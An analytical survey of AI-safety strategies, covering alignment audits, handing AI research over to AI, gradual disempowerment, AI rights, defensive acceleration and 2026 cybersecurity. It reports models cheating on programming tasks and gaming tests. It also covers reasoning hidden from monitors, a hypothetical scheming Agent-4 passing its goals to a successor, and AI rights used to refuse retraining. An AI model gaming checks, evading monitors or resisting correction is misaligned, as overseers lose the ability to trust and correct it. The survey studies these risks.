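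From these, Anthropic hypothesizes that the process will end after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model that passes will very probably be aligned. It considers this likely but not certain. The essay's evidence was modest. In one trial, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing did not readily show. Audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found them cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly corrected this.

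A developer whose models have failed the audits many times should put less trust in one that finally passes, because repeated failures suggest that training rarely produces an aligned model. Suppose the audits miss 5 percent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one (illustrative figures again). If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in ten does, 31 percent of the models that pass are misaligned, and the developer needs about seven attempts on average to get a pass.

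This calculation leaves out the possibility that a change to the training may teach a model to get past the audit without removing the flaw. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed techniques might run the cycle thousands of times without making them much less effective. With only two or three techniques, a handful of attempts could be too many. Anthropic recommends that researchers deliberately build misaligned models and see whether the audits catch them. If one gets through, the audits clearly need work, but catching them all is only weak evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in so many ways.

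Anthropic intended the approach for systems at about the level of human experts, and expected it to fail for systems that reason much better than people. One reassurance in the essay was the expectation that a deceptive model would have to evade the audits without doing much more silent reasoning than the models of 2025 could. That reassurance has already weakened. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

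The break-ins of 2026 exposed a different weakness, which is that Anthropic knew about problems in its models but had not managed to fix them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says that earlier system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its models, had described both problems. Detecting a flaw protects people only if the developer then fixes it or stops using the model.

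AI companies have responded to the incidents in some of the right ways. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training afterward to improve safety. Whether such measures are enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic looks good to people who believe the main needs are operational excellence and caring about safety. If the problems go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

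### Leaving the work to AI

Bumpers are meant to produce AI that can help with the next stage, when systems become too capable for people to check. Handoff goes further because AI systems would do nearly all the work of designing and aligning their successors, deal with outside threats, and decide when to speed up or slow down. Redwood Research thinks this is probably the best option if developers are in a great hurry and cannot get more time, but that more time would be much better.

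To deserve this responsibility, AIs must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people they serve. They must also try their best at tasks that nobody can check, such as deciding whether a new theory of alignment is right, and have the judgement to do these tasks well. A model can excel at programming, where a test shows whether the code works, and still be poor at such tasks. Finally, AIs must let some group of people correct them, and must make sure that their successors do too.

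Redwood Research would hand the work over to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. Waiting for smarter AIs might gain little, since AIs no smarter than the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast.

The first AIs could have small flaws if they were still good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. If those successors did the same, the flaws would shrink over time. Redwood Research calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". But if the first AIs started just outside the basin, each generation would be less trustworthy than the last.

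A toy model shows how much could depend on the first AI's error rate. Each AI's score is the percentage of important judgements it gets wrong, and each generation's score is the previous score squared and divided by 20. If the first AI scores 18 percent, its successors score about 16, 13, 9 and then 4 percent. If it scores 22 percent, they score about 24, 29, 43 and then 92 percent. The formula is invented, but in practice tests might not be able to tell the two starting systems apart.

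A scheming AI would pass on its flaw deliberately. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) takes an example from *AI 2027*, in which thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 help to run an AI company's network security and advise its leaders. The company then has Agent-4 design and align a better system, Agent-5. Agent-4 seems loyal, but if it isn't, it can give Agent-5 its own goals instead of the company's, and Agent-5 will be better at hiding them. By then, the people checking Agent-4's work would depend on its advice and tools.

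Redwood Research guesses that with a good start, the AIs would have perhaps a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals. That figure can easily mislead, because Redwood mostly treats scheming as a separate problem and acknowledges that scheming accounts for much of the difficulty. If the chance of a good start were 50 percent, for example, the chance of success by this route would be about 45 percent.

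The AIs would also be short of time. Redwood Research thinks the extra effort needed to keep successors trustworthy could be negligible or ten times the effort that goes into making them more capable. If it is large, a careful project may fall behind a careless one. The careful project's AIs could try to gain time by negotiating with rivals or giving them better safety methods, much as a human leader in the race would.

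Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AIs in a position to take control if they chose to. They hand over decisions when AIs in practice determine what happens, even if a person still signs the orders. He compares the second case to a child king who always follows his vizier's advice. The king's word is law, but to predict whether the kingdom will go to war, one should study the vizier. Kokotajlo expects those in charge of AI to hand over trust too early, while the systems are still dangerous, and decisions too late, after people have begun to get in the way.

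One reader thought the idea of handing over trust was too vague to be useful. The reader argued that a company's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have given up control. The reader would rather ask how much oversight people keep and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. Both questions seem easier to answer by measurement. The reader also doubted that anyone would make a decision that felt like a handoff. If that is right, people may pass the point of no return without a clear decision that anyone could have objected to.

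### How near developers are to justified trust

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer can make for a system's safety into four kinds. The first three are that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm. The fourth, which people might use for much more powerful systems, relies on the word of credible AI advisers.

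Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines versions of the first three. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the possible harm. The argument about misalignment draws on four kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and direct assessment of the new ones. Anthropic says each kind makes misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness is that models behave better when they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is an early and modest example of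 using an AI to judge whether AI is safe.

METR's October review, which judged the risk probably low, only partly supported this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly quick and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

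METR's reassurance rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, the first of Clymer's arguments. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR again judged the catastrophic risk from July's models to be low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the abilities relevant to such research are getting harder to measure. This is a problem for a developer that relies on its models being too weak to do serious harm, because it needs to know when that stops being true.

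The best replacement would be direct evidence of a model's goals, and interpretability once seemed the most likely way to get it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text than with its earlier pursuit of a complete account of that activity. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. The team's shift to more immediate safety work makes sense given the recent incidents, but it moves effort from showing that a model is trustworthy to detecting untrustworthy models.

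Cotra sees a similar gap across the industry. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught it to game the tests. On present evidence, nobody is close to knowing that a handoff would be safe, but competition could push developers into one anyway.

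### Losing influence without a rebellion

Even if developers solve all this and every AI faithfully does what its owner wants, people could still lose control of their future, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

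The process needs no villain. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink, the government draws more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and so it pays more attention to the companies. They spend some of their profits on lobbying, and AI systems write more of the news, the entertainment and the advice that shape how people vote. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in the others. If workers produce 60 percent of a country's output, a general strike can bring down a government. If they produce 5 percent, the government can wait for it to end. (These figures are illustrative.)

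This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, except that it doesn't require a final shock. It might also look like handing over decisions without anyone having agreed to do so. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that a president who makes every decision personally, but bases them all on an AI's briefings, has already handed over a lot.

Critics reply that aligned AIs could warn people about this, explain which policies would protect them, and bargain on their behalf. This is a serious objection, since a person with a brilliant and loyal adviser is much harder to exploit. But knowing about a problem does not always let people solve it. A company that keeps its human staff out of concern for society may go bankrupt, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals. Aligned AIs would help most if they could also help people reach binding agreements, which people would have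 to do while they still had some bargaining power.

Another reply is that people don't need jobs to have influence, because they can own the companies and the machines. Retired people live on pensions and investments today, and politicians listen to them. But retired people also have votes, and working relatives who expect to retire one day. Ownership also depends on courts and police enforcing it. If those institutions no longer needed the public for anything, owning shares might not protect people for long.

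Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions whether losing influence would be so bad. It argues that, on several plausible moral views, a way of making decisions is good if the decisions are good, whether or not people have a democratic say. The decisions might affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans, which could outweigh the harm of leaving humans out. A compromise might also let people keep nearby resources and stay involved in the decisions they care about most. This supports handing power to AIs that would use it well, but does little to address concerns about gradual disempowerment, in which competition determines where power goes and nobody first asks whether the AIs have good judgement. Anyone who counts loss of autonomy as a failure to survive will also want more than good decisions.

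Kulveit and his co-authors propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the use of AI in some roles, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also call for research on how to keep whole societies, not only individual AIs, aligned with human interests. Much of this is political work that an alignment researcher cannot do alone.

### Making peace with AIs

Cappelen and colleagues offer a different proposal, for the case where alignment only half succeeds and AIs neither care about people nor wish them harm. How people treat these AIs may then determine whether the two sides fight. The proposal is to treat the AIs as partners, give them rights, and invest in space so that people and AIs compete less for resources.

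One of them, Simon Goldstein, developed the idea with the legal scholar Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Today an AI cannot own anything, and its developer may retrain it or switch it off at any time. An AI whose goals differ from its developer's therefore has little to gain by cooperating, and a developer who knows this has reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from trade, and each would lose that profit by attacking.

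Suppose, for example, that each side gets 5 if neither attacks. A surprise attack gives the attacker 8 and the victim 0, and an open fight gives each side 2. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to 10 for each side, attacking is better only if the other side attacks. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman describe between states.

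The bargain lasts only while AIs gain more from trade than from conquest. An AI that could take everything at little risk might value an attack at far more than 10. People would also have less to sell once AIs did every job better. A weaker trading partner is normally still useful because the stronger one has limited time, but an AI can copy itself to do more work. It might eventually get more from the land and energy that keep a person alive than from anything that person could do.

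Rights could also conflict with the other approaches to safety. Anthropic's bumpers depend on the developer being free to retrain any model that shows signs of misalignment, and a model with a right to refuse could stop that. Property rights for AIs might speed up gradual disempowerment. If AIs started with 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 5 percent, they would own half of everything in about 22 years without breaking any law. Governments could tax or cap that wealth, but the AIs would then have less reason to keep the peace.

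## Could stronger defences make dangerous AI survivable?

Another theory of victory is to build defences strong enough for humanity to survive even though many people will have AI that can do great harm. A moratorium aims instead to stop people building dangerous AI, and alignment aims to make powerful AI harmless. The defensive strategy requires neither a worldwide halt nor a winner everyone can trust, but defences have to stay ahead of attacks for as long as AI keeps improving.

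### From the order of inventions to defensive acceleration

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that governments probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because some of the world's many independent powers will ignore a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, since a single violation might be fatal. But people have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

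Bostrom did not expect that the right order could always be achieved. If self-replicating machines proved much easier to build than any protection against them, he wanted a coalition of states to restrict the technology until the protection was ready, and to use force as a last resort against states that refused. He also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, because it could reduce other risks and people would have to face its dangers eventually anyway.

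In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into an approach for governments and research funders. They took clean energy as their model, since cheap solar power makes it easier to give up coal. Besides delaying technologies that increase a risk, people can advance safety technologies that make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies that protect people from it, and substitutes that replace it. This works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors found that both are sometimes possible, and proposed using the approach alongside other regulation.

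Vitalik Buterin gave the idea its current name, defensive acceleration or "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He supported it partly for political reasons. He thought too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power", and he argued that people who can protect themselves need less government control. Switzerland's mountains helped it stay independent while its cantons kept much of the power. Similarly, a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to lock people in their homes.

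In nine polls that Buterin ran on social media, most people preferred a ten-year delay of highly advanced AI to letting any one company, government or international body monopolise it. Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that followers of the co-founder of a decentralised currency network would be expected to dislike central control. Moulange writes in *Securing the Interface* that many people also turn to stronger defences because restricting AI is unpalatable and can seem impossible.

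### How a defence spreads

In software, a defence protects people only after a long series of steps. Somebody finds a flaw, confirms that it is real and tells the program's maintainers. They write and publish a correction, called a patch, which everyone who runs the program then has to install. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who delays installing it may be in more danger than before.

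Suppose the owners of half the remaining vulnerable machines install a patch each month. After three months, one machine in eight is still open to attack. The slowest owners are often organisations with few technical staff, or ones like hospitals and factories that can't easily switch their machines off. Their delay can also put others at risk, because attackers can enter a well-protected company through a supplier.

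Defenders also have some advantages. A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, using the same AI that attackers will have later. Once everyone has installed a patch, attackers have to find another flaw. Defence should eventually win if programs contain a limited number of serious flaws and AI finds them faster than programmers add new ones, but defenders will have to keep patching indefinitely if each better model finds flaws that earlier ones missed.

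A pandemic defence can succeed without reaching everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, fully protecting a little over two thirds of people is enough to make the outbreak shrink. Speed matters more than coverage. Buterin hopes for a system that detects a new disease automatically and gives people around the world a vaccine within a month, perhaps as a nasal spray made locally. Cleaner indoor air would slow the disease in the meantime, but the ventilation has to be in place before anyone knows which disease is coming. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 infections when the alarm sounds. If infections double every three days, there will be about a million a month later. If better ventilation stretches the doubling time to ten days, there will be only 8,000.

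### When would defence be a victory?

Convergence Analysis considers a lasting defensive advantage existentially secure. It also keeps humanity's options open, because people would only postpone dangerous technologies until the protections were ready. But the advantage has to exist in every domain where an attack could be fatal, and survive every improvement in AI. Suppose there are five such domains and ten more generations of AI, and defence has an independent 99 percent chance of holding in each domain during each generation. The chance that it holds everywhere is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

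Attacks may be fatal in fewer domains than this suggests. A cyberattack that emptied every bank account would be a disaster, but people could recover from it. Defence can also help people survive an attack it fails to stop. Buterin notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so communities could save many lives if they were able to produce their own food and power. This kind of protection is also hard to turn into a weapon.

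It is much less clear that these defences would protect people from a superintelligence. Buterin calls superintelligent AI "the big elephant in the room" that his defences do not yet address. If attacks come at machine speed, AI will have to run most of the defences, and a misaligned AI in charge of a country's networks or vaccine factories would already be past them. The strategy therefore needs trustworthy AI to run the defences, even if it can tolerate untrustworthy AI elsewhere. It also does little about gradual disempowerment, which involves no attack.

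If defence stays ahead for only a few years, it only buys time, which could still be valuable if people used it to make progress on alignment or reach an agreement. Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory of victory, such as a moratorium, than alone. Buterin's proposals have moved in that direction. In a sequel, *d/acc: one year later*, he proposed legal liability for people who build, deploy or use AI, and a global "soft pause" built into hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent, according to the news site ChainCatcher (2025).

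### What defence may be unable to do

Some attacks may have no practical defence. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make for anyone who knew how. If such recipes exist, people are safe only because nobody has discovered them, and he thinks the only sensible protection is to avoid learning them. AI that speeds up all of science makes this harder.

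Nobody knows whether a single cheap attack could be fatal. Nielsen says that defensive acceleration seems very sensible if not, and is still a good start if so. He also observes that people have often responded to worse threats with stronger measures, as they did with the ozone hole. But those threats developed over years, which gave people time to respond. Someone who thinks a single cheap attack could be fatal should put more weight on restricting access to the most capable AI, just as Bostrom emphasised restricting access to self-replicating machines.

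Markets also underfund protection. A company that makes a building's air safer protects visitors who pay it nothing, and a volunteer who fixes a widely used program may earn nothing. Nielsen notes that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin agrees that profit-seeking won't automatically produce the right technologies, but argues that deliberate effort can change what is profitable. His example is solar power, which became cheap because decades of concern about climate change brought in engineers and public money. Convergence Analysis suggests that governments could subsidise defensive research and prohibit some offensive technologies. This is possible within one country, but holding back offensive AI everywhere could require the same international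 cooperation as a moratorium.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and a country could harm its enemies by withholding a vaccine. Harvard's Belfer Center says every stage of AI-enabled biotechnology, from the AI models to the biological data and the manufacturing, is useful for both medicine and weapons. Buterin accepts that some cases will be ambiguous but does not think they defeat the principle, and some technologies, such as air filters, are fairly clearly defensive.

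General-purpose AI is the hardest case, because the same model can help either a defender or an attacker find a flaw. Who gets the model first may matter more than what kind of technology it is.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders first access through Project Glasswing. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Targets Rising Cyber Threats From Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic (2026) shared it with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners, and then with more than 40 other organisations. The model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

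By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that progress used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and is now limited by how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. At the announcement in April, 99 percent of the flaws the model had found still needed attention, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. An attacker may need only one flaw, and fixing 99 percent of ten thousand would still leave a hundred.

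The project gave defenders a head start, but a short one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the British government's simulated attacks from start to finish, which suggested that the gains were not confined to one developer. Anthropic then made a similar model generally available in June.

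Attackers can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and it has since measured smaller gaps. AISI cautions that these measurements do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the recent jumps in hacking ability. If the gap stays near six months, defenders have about that long to fix the security flaws that each new generation of AI can find.

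GPT-5.5 completed the attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. Experts build each of AISI's ranges with a chain of weaknesses, which a model has to work through without help, starting from the point where an attacker first gets into the network.

These ranges lack the active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts that an attacker would face in a well-defended network. AISI's results therefore show how fast attack is improving, but measuring the balance between attack and defence would require tests with equally capable AI on both sides. OpenAI's newer models also fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the highest category, Elite.

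Safeguards would stop some attackers from using these models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 26 attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

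The most promising route to a lasting defence is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given property instead of testing it on examples. This work has been slow. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI that can write long, computer-checkable proofs in mathematics might make verification much faster.

A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, and a more capable attacker can't undo it. But it covers only the properties somebody chose to prove, under stated assumptions. Even if a program is proven never to crash with a memory error, for example, an attacker could still steal a password or exploit a badly configured server. Programmers have verified very little of the software in use, so most organisations will depend on patches for years.

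Patching in a hurry can itself cause failures. In July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software, which crashed millions of Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. AI did not cause that failure, but the more flaws AI finds, the more updates organisations will have to install in a hurry. If one patch in a thousand caused a serious failure (an illustrative rate), an organisation that installed 2,000 patches should expect two such failures. Testing each patch more carefully would prevent some failures but leave the flaws open for longer.

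Cybersecurity is an unusually favourable test for defensive acceleration. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, its effect is easy to check, and many large companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. Yet in 2026, even with early access to a leading model, defenders found flaws faster than they could patch them. Proofs that software is secure might eventually change that, but no equivalent proof exists for a human body or a city's water supply, so success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that defence can win in biology.

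### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Defence might also come from the AIs themselves. In Dung's survival story, many AIs are misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Buterin calls a deliberate attempt to create such a world "polytheistic AI". Companies and countries would develop many AIs, and no single AI would become far more powerful than the rest. Supporters see this as a way to avoid both a rogue superintelligence and a human dictator.

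Buterin doubts that the balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. The people who run that network made a coordinated effort to prevent any one program from dominating it, rather than leaving it to the market, and reduced the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. Buterin thinks no force could restore the balance if an AI more powerful than people pulled ahead of its rivals. Nielsen agrees, because one or a few winners very often take most of an information market.

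Whether a small lead grows depends on how much AI speeds up its own improvement. In an invented example, two projects have capability scores of 2.2 and 2. If both scores double every year, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. If more capable AI also improves faster, so that each score is squared every year, the scores after three years are about 549 and 256, and the leader is more than twice as capable. The leading companies of 2026 have stayed close together, which is some evidence against a runaway lead so far. But people still direct much of their research, and the companies may not stay close once AI does all of it.

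Amadori sees only two ways a balance could be stable. In the first, AI's ability to wage war reaches the limits of physics, so nobody can gain a further advantage. He thinks rivals are unlikely to get that far without one of them first pulling far enough ahead to win. In the second, the AIs enforce an agreement, either by building a new AI that serves all of them or by monitoring one another. He argues that by the time AIs can make such agreements on their own, they are already fairly superhuman or largely in charge of the world, so people need to have made them trustworthy beforehand. He is more open to people making an international agreement themselves and using weaker AIs to monitor it.

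Amadori's conditions may be too strict for a balance that only has to last a few years. Nuclear powers have avoided war with each other for decades without reaching the limits of physics or creating a common enforcer. But their weapons changed slowly, and everyone understood the effects. A commenter on Convergence Analysis's essay argued that a truce among AI powers could not be expected to last more than a few years as machines became more intelligent.

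Even a stable balance might not protect people. AIs strong enough to deter one another have no need to deter humans, and they could agree to divide up resources that people depend on. People would need at least one of the powerful AIs to be on their side, which brings back the problem of alignment. Buterin expects people in such a world would otherwise end up as pets. He prefers that people merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a person involved in each decision and moving on to brain-computer interfaces. Nielsen is more pessimistic about merging, because the people who make the tools would gain control over everyone who depends on those tools.

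## How can the binding constraint be found?

Every route to survival has several requirements. For example, a moratorium requires governments that are willing to stop, and a handoff requires AI systems that deserve trust. Nobody has the people or the money to work on every requirement at once. The binding constraint is the factor whose improvement would now raise the chance of success most for a given effort. A bakery with a full storeroom and only one oven is limited by the oven, so buying more flour won't help it sell more bread. The constraint is harder to find in AI safety because nobody has been through the whole process even once.

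### Putting numbers on a route

To find the binding constraint, an analyst can start with one route to success, list what it needs, and estimate the chance of meeting each need, supposing that people meet the others. The analyst can then raise each of these chances in turn by the same amount, see how much the overall chance of success rises, and compare that gain with the resources the improvement would take.

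Suppose a negotiated slowdown works only if researchers find a reliable way to align AI, the leading governments agree to wait for it, and inspectors catch anyone who cheats. If the chances of these are, for illustration, 60, 20 and 50 percent, the slowdown has a 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 percent chance of working.

| Need | Chance now | Chance that the route works if this need gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|
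| Alignment method | 60% | 7% |
| Agreement | 20% | 9% |
| Inspection | 50% | 7.2% |

Better alignment research helps only if governments agree and inspections work, which happens 10 percent of the time. A better chance of agreement helps whenever the research and inspections succeed, which happens 30 percent of the time. Money is therefore best spent on the need least likely to be met, unless that need is much more expensive to improve. Agreement stops being the best use of money if raising its chance by ten percentage points costs more than three times as much as the same gain for alignment research, or more than 2.5 times as much as the same gain for inspections.

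How hard a need is to improve matters, because needs can be weak for different reasons. If hardly anyone has tried to get an agreement, a little effort might make one much more likely. If many people have tried and governments still refuse, the same effort might add only two percentage points to the chance of an agreement, while it would add six to alignment or five to inspection. Any one of those gains would raise the route's chance to 6.6 percent, so it would make no difference which need people worked on.

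The advice changes when either of two routes would be enough. If two independent routes have 60 and 20 percent chances of working, at least one works 68 percent of the time. Adding ten points to the likelier route raises this to 76 percent, while adding them to the other raises it only to 72. Improving the likelier route helps more because an improvement to one route matters only when the other fails, and the less likely route fails more often.

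Real strategies mix both patterns. Suppose the slowdown has a 6 percent chance of success and an unrelated alternative has a 30 percent chance. Raising the chance of agreement by ten points would increase the overall chance of success from about 34 to 36 percent, but raising the alternative's chance by ten points would increase it to about 44 percent. Someone who correctly identifies the weakest part of one plan may therefore still do more good by working on another.

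### What nature fixes and what people can change

Carlsmith offers a list of needs that doesn't depend on choosing a route first. In a 2025 essay he separates the problem profile, meaning the technical facts that fix how hard alignment is whatever people do, from the competence profile, meaning the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid failure. Whether ordinary training tends to produce scheming AIs belongs to the problem profile. How developers respond if it does belongs to the competence profile. The overall chance is a sum over all the profiles the world might face:

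P(avoiding failure) = sum of P(profile) × P(avoiding failure, given that profile)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that alignment has a 30 percent chance of being easy, in which case people would avoid failure 95 percent of the time; a 40 percent chance of being moderately hard, in which case they would avoid it 50 percent of the time; and a 30 percent chance of being very hard, in which case they would avoid it 5 percent of the time. Their overall chance of avoiding failure is then 50 percent. People can't make the problem easier, so they can raise that chance only by doing better at a given level of difficulty.

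Carlsmith names three "security factors" that make a civilisation competent in this sense:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In his picture, each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are coated in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch for seeing it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

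To see how the factors combine, suppose a developer's frontier is at 40 on an invented scale and rises by 10 points a year, while its safety range is at 60 and rises by 6. The frontier passes the range in five years. Speeding up safety work to 8 points a year doubles that to ten years, and so does slowing the frontier to 8. But if the developer can measure each quantity only to within 10 points, it may have no margin left today. It might stop too early or too late, even if it is willing to stop.

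One careful developer isn't enough if another is careless, so Carlsmith also counts what developers share, such as published research, common tests and enforceable rules. He adds "backdrop capacity", which is how well a civilisation works in general, including its wealth, education, institutions and ability to settle conflicts. This is so broad that almost any good cause could be said to improve it, which makes it a poor guide to what to work on next.

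#### Three pillars

An older model has three pillars: technical alignment, careful decisions about which systems to deploy, and coordination between potential deployers. Success takes 100 points. A civilisation could get about 33 from each pillar, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others, but it generally needs at least a few from each. Carlsmith's restraint covers most of the deployment and coordination pillars, and his risk evaluation covers telling real solutions from false ones, which is part of the deployment pillar.

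The two models can lead to different priorities, because one lends itself to multiplying chances and the other adds points. If people multiply chances, the weakest need usually deserves attention first. If they add points, ten points are worth the same from any pillar, so they should pursue whichever are easiest to gain. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A cheap and obviously reliable alignment method would leave little for diplomats to do, but diplomacy alone can't make a superintelligence safe. The pillars also help one another. For example, a foolproof way to read an AI's mind would be technical progress and would also make most deployment decisions easy.

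#### Milestones along the way

Carlsmith calls intermediate goals "waystations". Examples include a global pause, AI that can do alignment research, formal proofs that a system is safe, a powerful coalition of states worried about safety, and humans with enhanced abilities. MIRI's leaders favour a pause followed by human enhancement, but Carlsmith warns that a person with human motives and the means to seize power isn't automatically safe.

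A good waystation makes the rest of the path much easier, and its requirements are easier to list than those of a final victory. Listing them can also show which kind of work would be wasted. For example, AI could help governments negotiate and monitor a pause, but Carlsmith notes that if they could already impose one and don't want to, it is unclear how much extra AI labour would help.

He is wary of a related idea, the "pivotal act", which is a single dramatic step that saves the world with the help of AI. The idea assumes that the world is otherwise doomed, and it can mislead people about the kind of improvement they need. Many small gains in competence might also save the world.

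### Planning for worlds where effort counts

People also have to decide which possible worlds to plan for. *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a 2023 talk by Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three. Whatever people do, they are safe in a bumper world, like a child bowling with barriers over the gutters, and doomed in a waterfall world. In a tightrope world, the outcome depends on how carefully they act. Garfinkel advises people who work on catastrophic risk to plan mostly as if they were in a tightrope world, even if that is not very likely.

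Suppose the chances are 60 percent for the bumper world, 30 percent for the waterfall and 10 percent for the tightrope. A project that helps only in the tightrope world, raising the chance of success there from 40 to 60 percent, adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance. The project should therefore be designed for the tightrope world, but the decision about whether it is worth doing should account for that world's 10 percent probability.

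It is unclear how much protection a tightrope world needs, because better safety knowledge, defences and constraints on developers can partly replace one another. Garfinkel also thinks that measures far too weak to remove the risk can still be useful if they lower its peak or bring it down sooner. If the yearly risk were 4 percent for ten years, the total risk would be about 34 percent. Halving either the yearly risk or the number of years would reduce the total to about 18 percent.

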